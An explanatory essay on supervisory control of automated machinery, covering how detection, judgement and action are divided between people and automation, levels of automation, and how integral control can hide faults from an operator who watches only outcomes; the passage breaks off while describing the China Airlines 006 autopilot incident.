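# Dividing detection, judgement and action between people and automation when only outcomes are monitored

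## Supervisory control and what a supervisor can watch

In supervisory control, a person sets a machine's goals and monitors it while a computer controls it from moment to moment. The person occasionally steps in to change a target or to take over when something has gone wrong. Airline pilots work this way when they use autopilot, as do operators in power stations, chemical plants and factories with robots. Engineers and psychologists have studied supervisory control since the 1960s because supervising is a different job from steering, and the supervisor usually sees much less of what the machine is doing.

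The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarise what happened for the manager. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine experts, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) put a computer in the place of the staff. In their strict definition, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer "closes a control loop" through its own sensors and effectors (the valves, motors or arms it acts with). Closing a loop means measuring the effect of an action and correcting the next action accordingly.

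For example, a tank holds a liquid that gives off heat as it reacts and has to stay at 80 °C. A controller compares the reading from a thermometer in the tank with 80. If the liquid is too warm, the controller opens a valve to let more coolant flow around the tank, and if the liquid is too cool, it closes the valve a little. The operator, in a control room, sees only the temperature on the screen. Temperature is the controlled variable here, the quantity that the automation holds at a target.

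Sheridan and Hennessy also give a broader definition, which covers computers that turn a person's command into detailed actions without checking the effect. Engineers call this open-loop control. An example would be a computer that set the coolant valve to the same position every morning and ignored the thermometer. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor may not know which kind of computer it is, since the supervisor sees and acts only through it. In the tank, the confusion could last a long time, because a fixed valve opening that happens to suit today's reaction gives the same 80 °C on the screen as a working controller, and the difference shows only when the amount of heat changes.

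### Origins in remote handling

Supervisory control grew out of handling things at a distance. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who did much to define the field, recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that from about 1945 operators in nuclear laboratories worked on radioactive material through mechanical arms, with a hand on one end of the linkage and a gripper on the other. Direct control works badly when the arm is on the Moon, because a radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to get there and back, and the operator sees each movement after it has happened. Sheridan's colleague William Ferrell found that people could still work with a delay by moving a little, waiting for the picture to catch up and then moving again. But the job took longer, and with a long delay and a complicated task it might take intolerably long.

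Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, considered how to design machines that could do complicated work on the Moon on command from Earth. Supervisory control offered a way around the communication delay, because a person could send goals to a computer at the remote site, which would close the control loop there. Sheridan adds that it had advantages even without a delay, since a gripper about to drop something needs a faster reaction than a distant human can supply.

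*A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1966), a master's thesis under Sheridan, is an early illustration of this change of role. Subjects used a pair of simulated fingers to move a block across a computer screen and put it into a hole. They could steer the fingers throughout or call up any of three automatic routines. One grasped and lifted the block, another lowered it and searched for the hole, and the third set it down and let go. While a routine ran, steering had no effect, but the subject could switch the routine off. McCandlish counted the commands each subject sent as a rough measure of how much attention the task demanded. He cautiously concluded that supervising had some advantages when the task was hard to do by direct control. His subjects were three friends, so the experiment is better evidence of what people meant by supervisory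 control in 1966 than of how well it works.

By the 1980s the term covered aircraft, ships, power generation and manufacturing as well as remote arms. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), an essay written in the mid-1980s, describes the development in six stages. At first a person works on the task by hand. Displays and controls come next, then computers that first assist the person and later close the loop themselves. In the later stages one computer sits with the person and another with the task, possibly far away. Finally, one person supervises several such processes at once, with a good deal of machinery between the person and each process.

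### The supervisor's five functions

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five functions, which Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, still take as the standard description. In the case of the tank they come to something like this:

- Plan: decide, before the process starts, that 80 °C is the right temperature and what to do if the cooling fails.
- Teach: enter the target and any limits into the controller. Sheridan and Hennessy say "instruct", and elsewhere Sheridan says "program".
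- Monitor: watch the automatic operation to see that it goes to plan, and detect failures.
- Intervene: take over in an emergency, or when the batch is finished and the tank needs a new goal.
- Learn: use the experience to plan better next time.

These functions run at different speeds. In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, watching and small adjustments follow one another with little or no delay. It takes longer for an intervention to lead back to new instructions, and longer still for what people learn to change their plans. An operator may check the temperature every few minutes, but the company may revise its cooling procedure only once in several years.

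Sheridan also gives a six-function version of the list in *Automation*, with the diagnosis of problems as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. A person can see that a number is wrong without knowing why, and the right intervention usually depends on the cause. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* makes the similar point that the operator must estimate the state of the system before deciding whether it needs human help. The five-part list makes it easy to overlook how much information this estimate takes.

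The five functions may also be divided among several people. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who named only two kinds of task that automation leaves to an operator: monitoring and taking over. This fairly describes many control rooms, where engineers do the planning and teaching long before the shift begins and managers do most of the learning afterwards.

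### Detection, judgement and action

The five functions describe a job, but for a single event within that job it is more useful to distinguish just detection (noticing that something has changed), judgement (deciding what the change means and what to do about it) and action (carrying out that decision).

Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case of supervisory control, a lift with an attendant, involves detection, judgement and action. The doors close by themselves. The attendant sees a woman coming down the corridor (detection), decides that she means to get in rather than walk past (judgement), and presses the "door open" button (action). The machinery then reverses the doors.

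If a beam of light across the doorway replaces the attendant, the machine detects and acts, and judgement is reduced to a rule, fixed in advance by a person, that the doors open when anything breaks the beam. This works well for an arm in the doorway but does not help the woman in the corridor, who has not reached the beam. If the lift instead has a buzzer that sounds when something blocks the doors, and the attendant does the rest, only detection is automated. The degree of automation may therefore differ between parts of the work, although Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, became known for a single ten-step scale.

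Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction in *Humanwashing*. They complain that "human in the loop", a phrase companies and regulators now use to reassure people about decisions made with AI, blurs two meanings. Someone "in the loop" in the office sense receives information and normally need not act on it. Someone in a control loop, in Sheridan's sense, can change what the machine does next. The complaint seems right for older machines too. A person with an emergency stop button and no useful display can act but has little reason to choose one moment over another, while a person with excellent displays and no button can only watch.

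### Four things to watch

Suppose that the supervisor does have a button. What can he or she watch in order to decide when to press it? In the cooling loop there are four candidates:

- What the machine senses, which is the thermometer reading that goes into the controller.
- What it commands, which is the signal that the controller sends to the valve, for example to open to 40 per cent.
- How hard it works, or its control effort. In the tank this is how far the valve really stands open and how much coolant flows, compared with the most that the valve and pump can deliver.
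- What results, which is the temperature of the liquid.

In a healthy loop, the valve's position matches the controller's command, and the thermometer's reading matches the liquid's temperature. With a fault, they can differ. If the valve sticks, the command may be 40 per cent while the valve is only 25 per cent open. If the thermometer reads two degrees low, the controller will hold the reading at 80 degrees while the liquid is at 82.

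In many plants, the operator's screen shows the reading from the same thermometer that the controller uses, so if that thermometer is faulty, the operator sees the wrong temperature too. She is watching what the machine senses, even though she believes she is watching the result. To watch the result, she would need a second thermometer or some other sign of the liquid's temperature that does not depend on the first.

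In the early idea of supervisory control, the supervisor received more than results. Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* says that a remote machine's supervisor gets information about accomplishments, difficulties and concerns and, on request, raw sensor data. Only accomplishments are results in the sense used here. Difficulties and concerns come closer to control effort, and the raw data are what the machine senses. The staff analogy ought to work the same way, since a decent employee who is struggling to meet a deadline says so before it passes. A coolant controller sends such a warning only if an engineer has built one in, and the tank as described has none.

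### Watching the outcome alone

Outcome-only monitoring means watching only the results. Process monitoring means watching how the machine produces them, including what it senses, what it commands and how much margin it has left. "Outcome-only monitoring" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, and what counts as the outcome depends on whose goal is in question. For the technician who maintains the coolant valve, the outcome is the valve's position. For the operator, that position is a means of controlling the temperature, and for the plant manager, the temperature is a means to a good product. Sheridan and Hennessy describe control systems as layered in this way, with the reasons for a decision one level up and the resources for carrying it out one level down. A supervisor who watches only outcomes sees the level at which he or she has a goal and nothing below it.

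The label covers two situations that differ mainly in time scale. The operator at the tank watches a result that changes from minute to minute, and if the number starts to climb there may still be time to do something about the batch. A company or a regulator may instead judge a whole system by its accident record, months or years after the events, to decide whether to change a procedure, buy more of the same machines or let a service continue. Of Sheridan's functions, the operator is monitoring and may intervene, while the organisation is learning and planning.

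The two kinds of evidence also differ. A temperature can be read at any time, whereas an accident record consists mostly of days on which nothing happened, and a reader has to decide how to interpret them. Yet an operator checking a temperature at one moment and a regulator reviewing a decade of accident records can both mistakenly infer from a satisfactory outcome that the system behind it is sound.

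Watching only outcomes leaves a lot out, but people settle for it partly because it takes less equipment and attention. McCandlish listed the difficulty and cost of giving the operator adequate feedback among the obvious drawbacks of remote work, and every further measurement in a plant still needs a sensor, a connection and some of the operator's attention. His experiments gave some support for providing less feedback. Subjects who saw the scene only intermittently did not seem to perform worse, and he suggested that several operators might share one visual channel. But those subjects were moving a block with a working machine, so the result does not settle how much a person needs to see to notice that a machine is failing.

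Outcomes are also what people care about. A passenger, for example, wants to arrive unharmed, whatever sequence of commands the automation uses. Good design advice can also encourage designers to show only outcomes. Sheridan and Hennessy recommend giving the supervisor all the information appropriate to a decision "but no more". They also want the system to alert the supervisor to conditions such as failures, so their advice isn't quite a case for displaying one large number, though it is easy to read it that way. A supervisor may need far more information to decide to take over than to decide to leave the automation alone.

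Some machines work too quickly for a person to follow even with full access to their inner workings, like the gripper that must react before its distant operator could. Others are too complicated. Sheridan and Hennessy consider it characteristic of supervisory control that the supervisor cannot be aware of every event in the system at once, and might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even if they had the information. Tsamados and colleagues add a modern case, AI systems built on very large general-purpose models, whose behaviour is hard to predict or interpret.

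These reasons are sound and usually sufficient. Sheridan and Hennessy make a similar point about layered systems, where activity at other levels tends to be obscure to anyone working at one of them. They write that this separation can be efficient in normal operation but can make it very difficult for the supervisor to work out the system's state when operation is abnormal. This was a workshop's judgement rather than a measurement, but the tank example supports it. While the cooling works, the operator loses nothing by not knowing the valve's position. If the temperature begins to rise, she will want to know at once whether the valve is already fully open, but the screen shows only the temperature.

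## Dividing detection, judgement and action

The tank's operator sees only a temperature because an engineer decided, before the plant opened, to have a controller adjust the valve and to leave the rest to her. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment, call such decisions function allocation. They have looked for a principled way to make them since 1951 but have not agreed on one.

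### Fitts's list and Jordan's objection

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine colleagues wrote a report on air traffic control that included eleven statements about what people and machines do better. They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal over long periods, generalising from particular cases and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and other deductive work, and doing many things at once. The list is known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

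Applied to the tank, the list sensibly gives the controller the routine work of adjusting a valve every few seconds and leaves judgement to the operator. Some entries are out of date because Fitts was comparing people with the machines of 1951, and few would now call long-term storage a human strength. But De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, found it striking that researchers were still citing the list after sixty years, despite heavy criticism.

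One practical complaint is that the list has no numbers. To choose between an operator and a controller for a particular tank, an engineer needs to know how well each would perform with that tank and those displays. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 1985 review in which Price wrote that such data "do not now exist, and they probably never will".

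Nehemiah Jordan had made a more basic objection in 1963. He thought it was a mistake to compare people with machines, because the two are complementary. If an engineer can describe a task precisely enough to score a person and a machine on it, the description is already close to a specification for the machine, and the person will tend to lose. People contribute a flexibility that machines lack and that is hard to specify, but they are less consistent. Jordan thought designers should ask how the two can work together on a task, rather than which of them should do it.

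Sheridan later proposed, as a compromise, dropping the comparison and keeping the facts about what people and machines each do well. Niels Brandenburger, a human factors researcher at the German Aerospace Center, views Fitts more favourably. In a paper for ERA, the European Union's railway agency, he argues that allocating tasks by proficiency is a more promising guide for railways than a series of automation levels that ends with no staff.

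### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank drew up the best-known ladder in 1978, for undersea vehicles with remotely controlled arms. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, reproduce a later version by Sheridan, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a complete set of possible actions.
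3. The computer narrows the set to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto and then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
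10. The computer does everything and ignores the person.

Sheridan wanted to correct the popular idea that a system is either fully manual or fully automatic, and his list does that well. It works less well as a scale, because different things change at different points along it. From level 2 to level 4, the computer does more of the proposing. Levels 5 and 6 concern whether the computer needs the person's permission to act. From level 7 to level 9, the computer's power stays the same and only the amount the person is told changes.

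This last part of the scale matters for a supervisor who watches outcomes. Suppose the coolant controller works at level 8 and has opened the valve fully to hold 80 °C. It will report this if she asks, but she has no reason to ask while the screen shows a steady 80 °C.

The scale also doesn't specify who notices that a decision is needed. As Kristin Mühl of the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research explains in ERA's *Automated Railway*, the ten levels specifically concern decisions and the selection of actions. One level 5 system might monitor the tank all night and wake the operator with a proposal, while another might propose an action only when she notices the temperature and asks. Both are level 5 because the computer acts only with her approval, but only the first can detect a problem while she is asleep.

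### Four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this problem by splitting the work into four stages, based on a simple model of how people process information. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. The stages fit onto detection, judgement and action like this:

| Stage | Step | A computer's part in the tank |
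|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Detection | Reads the thermometer |
| Information analysis | Judgement: what it means | Predicts that the liquid will reach 85 °C in ten minutes |
| Decision selection | Judgement: what to do | Recommends more coolant |
| Action implementation | Action | Opens the valve |

The fit is not exact. A simple high-temperature alarm does a little analysis when it compares a reading with a limit, although most people would say it only detects. Endsley and Kaber divided the work differently in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. In their scheme, the computer may generate the options while the person chooses, or the reverse. So "judgement" covers at least three jobs (working out what is happening, thinking of responses and picking one),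 and a designer can divide them between people and automation.

The Patriot air defence missile system shows why the analysis stage should have its own entry. Hawley and colleagues report that Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring it. Patriot also attacked friendly forces an unacceptable number of times, which they attribute to misclassified radar tracks. Detection and action both worked in these attacks, because the radar detected an object and the missiles flew, but the system misidentified the object.

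Later researchers combined levels and stages into a single "degree of automation". According to ERA's paper, the degree rises when a machine has more independence within a stage or when automation extends to later stages. Using one number makes it easier for experimenters to rank several designs, but it no longer keeps the four stages separate.

### Trains and cars, step by step

Railways have their own scale, the Grade of Automation (GoA). An international standard for urban railways lists the tasks in running a train and specifies whether staff or a technical system is responsible for each one at each grade. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), by Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, reproduces the list.

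At GoA2 a driver sits in the cab while the train adjusts its own speed, and a separate protection system enforces the speed limits. (The regulator's copy of the list still assigns acceleration and braking at GoA2 to staff, which seems to conflict with Brandenburger's description, although a note adds that technical systems may carry out the staff's tasks.) The driver watches the instruments and the track. Staff also remain responsible for the doors, for checking that it is safe to start and for dealing with fire or derailment. The automation therefore detects an upcoming lower speed limit, works out the braking and brakes, but the driver has to do all three when a tree lies across the line.

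At GoA4 no staff need be on board. The Office of Rail and Road expects such a train to detect obstacles in its path, where safety requires it and as far as is reasonably practicable, and to brake automatically. As with the lift's light beam, a fixed rule replaces judgement, and the train stops for anything the sensors count as an obstacle. The train should not set off again by itself. An authorised person has to record the suspected cause of the stop, how it was resolved and that it is safe to continue. If the doors fail to close after a set number of attempts, they stay open, an alarm goes to the controllers, and someone competent must decide on the reset.

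So even at the highest grade of automation, a person still has to make a hard judgement, and now makes it further from the evidence. The driver could see the tree, but a controller has to rely on screens, without sound or vibration from the train, although the cameras may offer views that a driver never had. Drivers also notice things that aren't formally part of driving, such as track defects, severe weather or odd behaviour on a platform, and the regulator asks operators to consider how else they will detect these. Mühl reports that the Nuremberg metro retrained drivers as service staff who watch over the stations and step in when the automated trains have problems.

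A third scale, from the engineering body SAE International, covers cars and runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and respond to whatever the car does not handle. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when the car signals.

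The ladders are easier to compare for a single event, an obstacle lying ahead:

| System | Detection | Judgement | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train at GoA2 | Driver | Driver | Driver brakes |
| Train at GoA4 | Train's sensors | Fixed rule for stopping; authorised person for restarting | Train brakes; it moves again only after authorisation |
| Car at Level 2 | Car and driver; driver responsible | Car and driver; driver responsible | Car or driver |
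| Car at Level 3, within its conditions | Car | Car, including whether to request a takeover | Car; driver after a takeover |

A level number alone is a poor guide to the middle column, judgement. The GoA2 train and the Level 2 car are both numbered 2, but the train leaves the tree entirely to the driver, while the car may well brake for it. The car's driver must not count on that. SAE's levels mostly record who is responsible for a judgement, which can differ from who makes it. If the car has braked correctly for the last two hundred obstacles, the driver has very little judging to do but is still responsible for it.

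The GoA4 train is also hard to place on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because its level changes within a few minutes during a single incident with a tree. The train stops by itself and people hear about it afterwards, which is roughly level 7. A person then decides whether to restart it, which is closer to level 1.

Jamieson and Skraaning point out that SAE's levels of driving automation exclude active safety systems such as automatic emergency braking. A car at Level 0 can therefore detect a pedestrian, determine that a collision is close and brake hard, with no contribution from the driver.

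### A rule based on expected cost

None of these schemes includes a rule for choosing a profile. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) offers a criterion for one important case, deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The criterion uses the probability of a failure, how often each candidate misses a real failure or responds when there is none, and the value of right and wrong decisions. The designer chooses the candidate with the higher expected value, which is the average result over many occasions.

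If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule comes down to this:

expected cost = (chance of failure × miss rate × cost of a miss) + (chance of no failure × false-action rate × cost of a false action)

Take some invented figures for the tank. On any given shift the chance of a cooling failure is 0.01, and missing one costs 1,000 (in thousands of pounds, say). The operator misses 20 per cent of failures and shuts the process down needlessly on 1 per cent of the shifts without one. An automatic shutdown system misses only 2 per cent but acts falsely on 5 per cent. If a needless shutdown costs 10, the operator's expected cost per shift is

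0.01 × 0.20 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 10 = 2.00 + 0.10 = 2.10

and the machine's is

0.01 × 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70

The machine is clearly better. But if a needless shutdown ruins the batch and costs 100, the operator's expected cost rises to 2.99 and the machine's to 5.15, which makes the operator the better choice. Their expected costs are equal when a needless shutdown costs about 45. The operator and the machine perform the same in both cases, so a list of what each does better could not have determined which to use.

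The choice also depends on how rare failures are. With a false action back at 10, the machine loses its advantage once failures occur on fewer than about one shift in 450, because nearly all its shutdowns are then false.

Sheridan and Parasuraman note that the method can compare different modes of automation as well. Two obvious mixtures are to shut down if either the operator or the machine detects a failure, and to shut down only if both do. If their errors are independent, the same figures give:

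| Who can shut the process down | False action costs 10 | False action costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 2.10 | 2.99 |
| Machine alone | 0.70 | 5.15 |
| Either one | 0.63 | 5.93 |
| Only both together | 2.16 | 2.21 |

A mixture does best in each column, which gives Jordan some support. This also helps explain the GoA4 train, where stopping and restarting are separate decisions with very different consequences. The train can stop on the sensors' evidence alone because a needless stop mostly causes delay. A mistaken restart could kill someone, so the regulator also wants a person to agree before the train restarts.

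The table makes the large assumption that the operator and the shutdown system miss failures independently. If both rely on the thermometer that reads two degrees low, they will tend to miss the same failures, and "either one" will be worse than the table suggests. The operator's 20 per cent miss rate also depends on her screen, and a display of the valve's position might halve it. A company that looks only at outcomes will struggle to estimate that rate, since at one failure in a hundred shifts it would wait about 1,000 shifts to see ten failures, two of them missed. Price's complaint about data applies here as much as it does to Fitts.

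### Automation changes the person's task

The rule has another weakness, which it shares with Fitts's list. The designer has to assume that operator error rates looked up beforehand will still hold in the new design. Dekker and Woods (2002) object to this assumption in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* They argue that designers cannot hand part of the work to a machine and leave the rest unchanged, because the machine creates new work for people and new, often unexpected, ways of going wrong. Exploiting a machine's strength therefore does not simply remove a human weakness. They want designers to ask how people and automation can get along as members of a team do.

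The tank example supports these claims. An operator who worked the coolant valve by hand would know that today's batch was running hot because she had been opening the valve further all morning. Once the controller operates the valve, she has to check for this deliberately. She also has the new tasks of understanding what the controller is meant to do and when to distrust it, so her new job is not simply her old one without moving the valve.

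A simulator experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) also supports this point. Twelve pilots responded faster to warning lights and gauges when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer did the whole targeting task. Full automation gave the pilots less to do, but it may not have freed their attention, because they were still supposed to watch the targeting. Hancock had warned that full automation turns a task into an additional duty of monitoring.

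This criticism perhaps weakens the four stages less than it weakens Fitts's list. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and they proposed to evaluate a design first by its consequences for the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. A designer who follows their advice will at least look for the changes that concern Dekker and Woods, but it is less clear whether anyone can predict those changes from a level and a stage.

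### Do levels help designers?

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that levels of automation may help to predict how people perform on simple tasks, but they see little sign of this in complicated work, such as in control rooms and cockpits. They were replying to David Kaber, co-author of the 1999 scheme, and drew partly on a review by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments on the degree of automation. Only four of the 18 used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning compared those four with their own study of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. As automation increased, routine performance got worse in one of the five studies, got better in another and showed no relation in the other three. In their own study, more automation improved the operators' awareness of the situation, contrary to the usual worry that it will decline.

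Practitioners have also had trouble using levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a working group's report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had begun by defining the levels for their pilots as a simple hierarchy. The airlines gave this up because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, which cannot all be ranked from less to more automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect whose group had spent five or six meetings on levels of automation asked whether anyone present was finding the idea useful, and nobody said yes.

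According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber argues that levels of automation are useful, that finer-grained models could predict better, and that designers should keep the best guidance they have until someone offers a replacement. He also cites SAE's adoption of levels for cars as a sign that they are useful. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful in safety-critical work, and that the lack of a better one is no reason to believe it. They also borrow Jordan's diagnosis that when a field stays stuck despite hard work, the cause is probably faulty concepts rather than missing facts.

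They seem to have the stronger argument about prediction, but their evidence comes from only five studies, and a finding of "no relation" may only mean that an experiment was too small to detect one. They also have doubts about the method for ranking designs that they took from the review. The evidence gives designers little reason to rely on levels to predict how a control room crew will perform, but it doesn't show that the division of work makes no difference to the crew.

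It also doesn't count against using the steps to describe a system. An investigator who wants to know why a particular train did not stop for a tree can reasonably begin by describing who was supposed to see the tree, who was supposed to decide and who could brake. Jamieson and Skraaning worry that researchers who add separate scales for each stage and each function will describe one unique case after another and have no general predictions to offer a designer. That is a fair complaint if the aim is a general law, but the investigator is trying to explain a single case.

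## Faults that a controlled outcome hides

An operator who watches only the temperature will notice some faults at once and others not at all. Much of the difference comes from fault masking, in which automation compensates for a fault and the outcome looks normal. Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that sudden breakdowns are relatively easy to identify, but that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes it causes, so that trends "do not become apparent until they are beyond control".

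### How a controller removes the evidence

Suppose the tank needs 50 units of coolant a minute to stay at 80 °C, and a clean valve passes 100 when fully open, so the valve stands half open. Then debris lodges in it and cuts its capacity to 80.

1. Half open, the valve now passes only 40 units, and the liquid begins to warm.
2. The thermometer reads slightly more than 80, so the controller opens the valve further.
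3. At 62.5 per cent open the valve passes 50 units again, because 62.5 per cent of 80 is 50. The warming stops.

Where the temperature settles depends on the kind of controller. The simplest kind is proportional, which means that it opens the valve by a fixed amount for each degree of error. If that amount is 5 percentage points, the rule is

valve opening = 50 + 5 × (temperature − 80)

The valve has to stay at 62.5 per cent, and this rule keeps it there only if the temperature stays at 82.5 °C. The operator sees a lasting error of 2.5 °C and has good reason to ask about it.

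Many industrial controllers remove that error with integral action. They add a term that accumulates the error over time:

valve opening = 50 + 5 × error + k × (error accumulated so far)

where k is a positive number that the engineer chooses. As long as the liquid is even slightly too warm, the accumulated error keeps growing and the valve keeps opening. The valve can come to rest only when the error is zero, so if the loop settles at all, it settles at exactly 80 °C. The size of the blockage appears nowhere in this argument. A blockage of 10 units and one of 40 both end at 80 °C, provided that the valve has enough travel left.

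Specialists in fault detection describe this with the steady-state gain, the lasting change in a signal divided by the size of the constant fault that caused it. With proportional control, the 20-unit blockage raises the temperature by 2.5 degrees, a gain of 0.125 degrees per unit. With integral action, the gain from the fault to the temperature is zero. The valve opening rises by 12.5 points in both cases, a gain of 0.625 points per unit, so with integral action the fault has a lasting effect only on the valve opening.

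The temperature still rises briefly while the controller catches up, and an operator watching at the time might notice. But once the loop has settled, the operator can't detect the blockage from the temperature.

Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) point out in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* that the effects of a physical fault travel upwards through the layers of a plant, here from the valve to the flow to the temperature to the product. Integral action stops them just below the level the operator is watching.

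The thermometer that reads two degrees low is worse. The fault again has no steady-state effect on the displayed temperature, but this time the real temperature is wrong. The valve may also settle near its previous position, which would then be little help in detecting the fault.

### Fifty hours at 80 °C

A fault that grows slowly doesn't even cause a noticeable rise at the start. Suppose deposits build up in the clean valve and reduce its capacity by 1 percentage point an hour. To pass 50 units, the valve must open to 50 divided by its remaining capacity.

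| Hours | Capacity when fully open | Valve opening | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 80 °C |
| 10 | 90 | 56% | 80 °C |
| 20 | 80 | 62.5% | 80 °C |
| 30 | 70 | 71% | 80 °C |
| 40 | 60 | 83% | 80 °C |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 80 °C |
| 51 | 49 | 100% | Rising |

The temperature is not quite constant, because integral action moves the valve only while there is an error. But if a one-degree error opens the valve by 1 point a minute, the error near hour 50 is only about a thirtieth of a degree.

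After hour 50 the valve cannot open any further. The coolant flow is 1 unit short at hour 51 and 2 units short at hour 52, and the temperature climbs. To the operator, the trouble seems to begin at hour 50, when the controller can no longer compensate for it.

An alarm on the valve's position would have given her time. If it sounds at 75 per cent open, it goes off after about 33 hours, when the capacity has dropped to about 67 units, and gives her about 17 hours' warning. She should be careful about estimating the time left from the valve's movement, though. When the alarm sounds, the valve is opening at a little over 1.1 points an hour, and at that rate the last 25 points would take 22 hours. They take less than 17, because the valve has to open further for each unit of capacity lost than it did for the one before.

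She also can't tell from the alarm what is wrong. A valve that is 75 per cent open may be fouled, or it may be clean and open wider because the reaction is hotter. A flow meter would distinguish the two, since the fouled valve passes 50 units at that opening and the clean one passes 75.

The lost capacity can also matter before hour 50. At hour 40 the valve can pass at most 60 units. If a new batch then needs 65, which a clean valve could easily supply, the temperature starts to climb immediately, and someone who had watched only the temperature would probably blame the batch.

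Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should also monitor unusual movements of variables, and that they should "fail obviously". Fitts-style lists often include graceful degradation among people's strengths, meaning that their performance declines gradually instead of collapsing. Bainbridge thought computers should not copy this quality, because it makes failure harder to notice.

Taken literally, this advice would cause unnecessary shutdowns. A cooling system that shut down when the valve lost its first few units of capacity would ruin batches that the controller could have saved. Nor should an autopilot disconnect whenever an engine weakens. But a controller can keep compensating while a display shows how much it is compensating, so that the valve's failure is obvious even though the temperature degrades only gradually. This seems compatible with her advice about unusual movements.

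### What the temperature does and does not reveal

Fouling is only one of the things that can go wrong with the tank. Other faults differ in how soon the temperature reveals them, and in what would reveal them sooner:

| Fault | Displayed temperature | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant pipe bursts | Rises quickly | Flow meter |
| Contaminated ingredient makes the reaction far too hot | Rises once the valve is fully open | Valve opening, or a test of the ingredient |
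| Valve sticks half open | Normal until the reaction's heat changes | Valve position compared with the command |
| Valve fouls slowly | Normal for 50 hours | Valve opening |
| Thermometer reads two degrees low | Normal, although the liquid is too warm | Independent thermometer |
| Backup pump seizes | Normal until the main pump fails | Starting the backup pump |

Outcomes are therefore good evidence of faults that are abrupt, too large for the controller to correct, or outside what it corrects. They can also reveal faults that nobody thought of in advance. An engineer may never have imagined the contaminated ingredient or built a test for it, but the temperature will still rise.

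Rasmussen and Goodstein argued that designers cannot foresee the right response to every disturbance. They were wary of systems that store a designer's analysis of expected faults, because they thought these could give trivial answers in frequent situations and wrong answers in rare ones. Instead, they wanted computers to check whether sensors agree with one another and whether the measurements fit the known behaviour of the equipment and the balances of mass and energy. In the tank, a flow of 50 units through a valve that is 75 per cent open fails such a check, whether the cause is deposits, a weak pump or a blocked filter. The engineer needs to know how a healthy valve behaves, but not everything that might go wrong with it.

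These checks reduce the advantage of monitoring outcomes to catch unforeseen faults, but they don't remove it. They need extra sensors, and they miss any fault that leaves the measurements consistent. Rasmussen and Goodstein also suggest using data from routine operation to define what is normal. That could go wrong with slow fouling if engineers collected the data from a valve that was already half blocked.

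Checks on the running loop would not reveal the seized backup pump, because the pump plays no part in the loop. Somebody has to start the pump to find the fault. If a technician does this once a month, and the pump is equally likely to seize on any day, the fault will have existed for about two weeks on average when the technician finds it. Faults in alarms can stay hidden in the same way, and Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system was not working properly.

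Two faults can also cancel each other and produce a good outcome. If a thermometer reads two degrees low and someone has mistakenly entered the target as 78 instead of 80, the controller holds the reading at 78, the liquid is actually at 80, and the product comes out right. If a colleague then notices the wrong target and corrects it, the liquid warms to 82, and the correction looks like a mistake to anyone monitoring only outcomes.

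### China Airlines 006: control effort out of sight

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outermost right engine failed to speed up with the other three. The engine later stopped producing power. The flight recorder's data appear in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986).

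Uneven thrust made the aircraft tend to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would correct this mainly with the rudder, but this autopilot could not use the rudder for that. Instead, it turned the control wheel to the left, which moved the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. It could turn the wheel no further than about 23 degrees.

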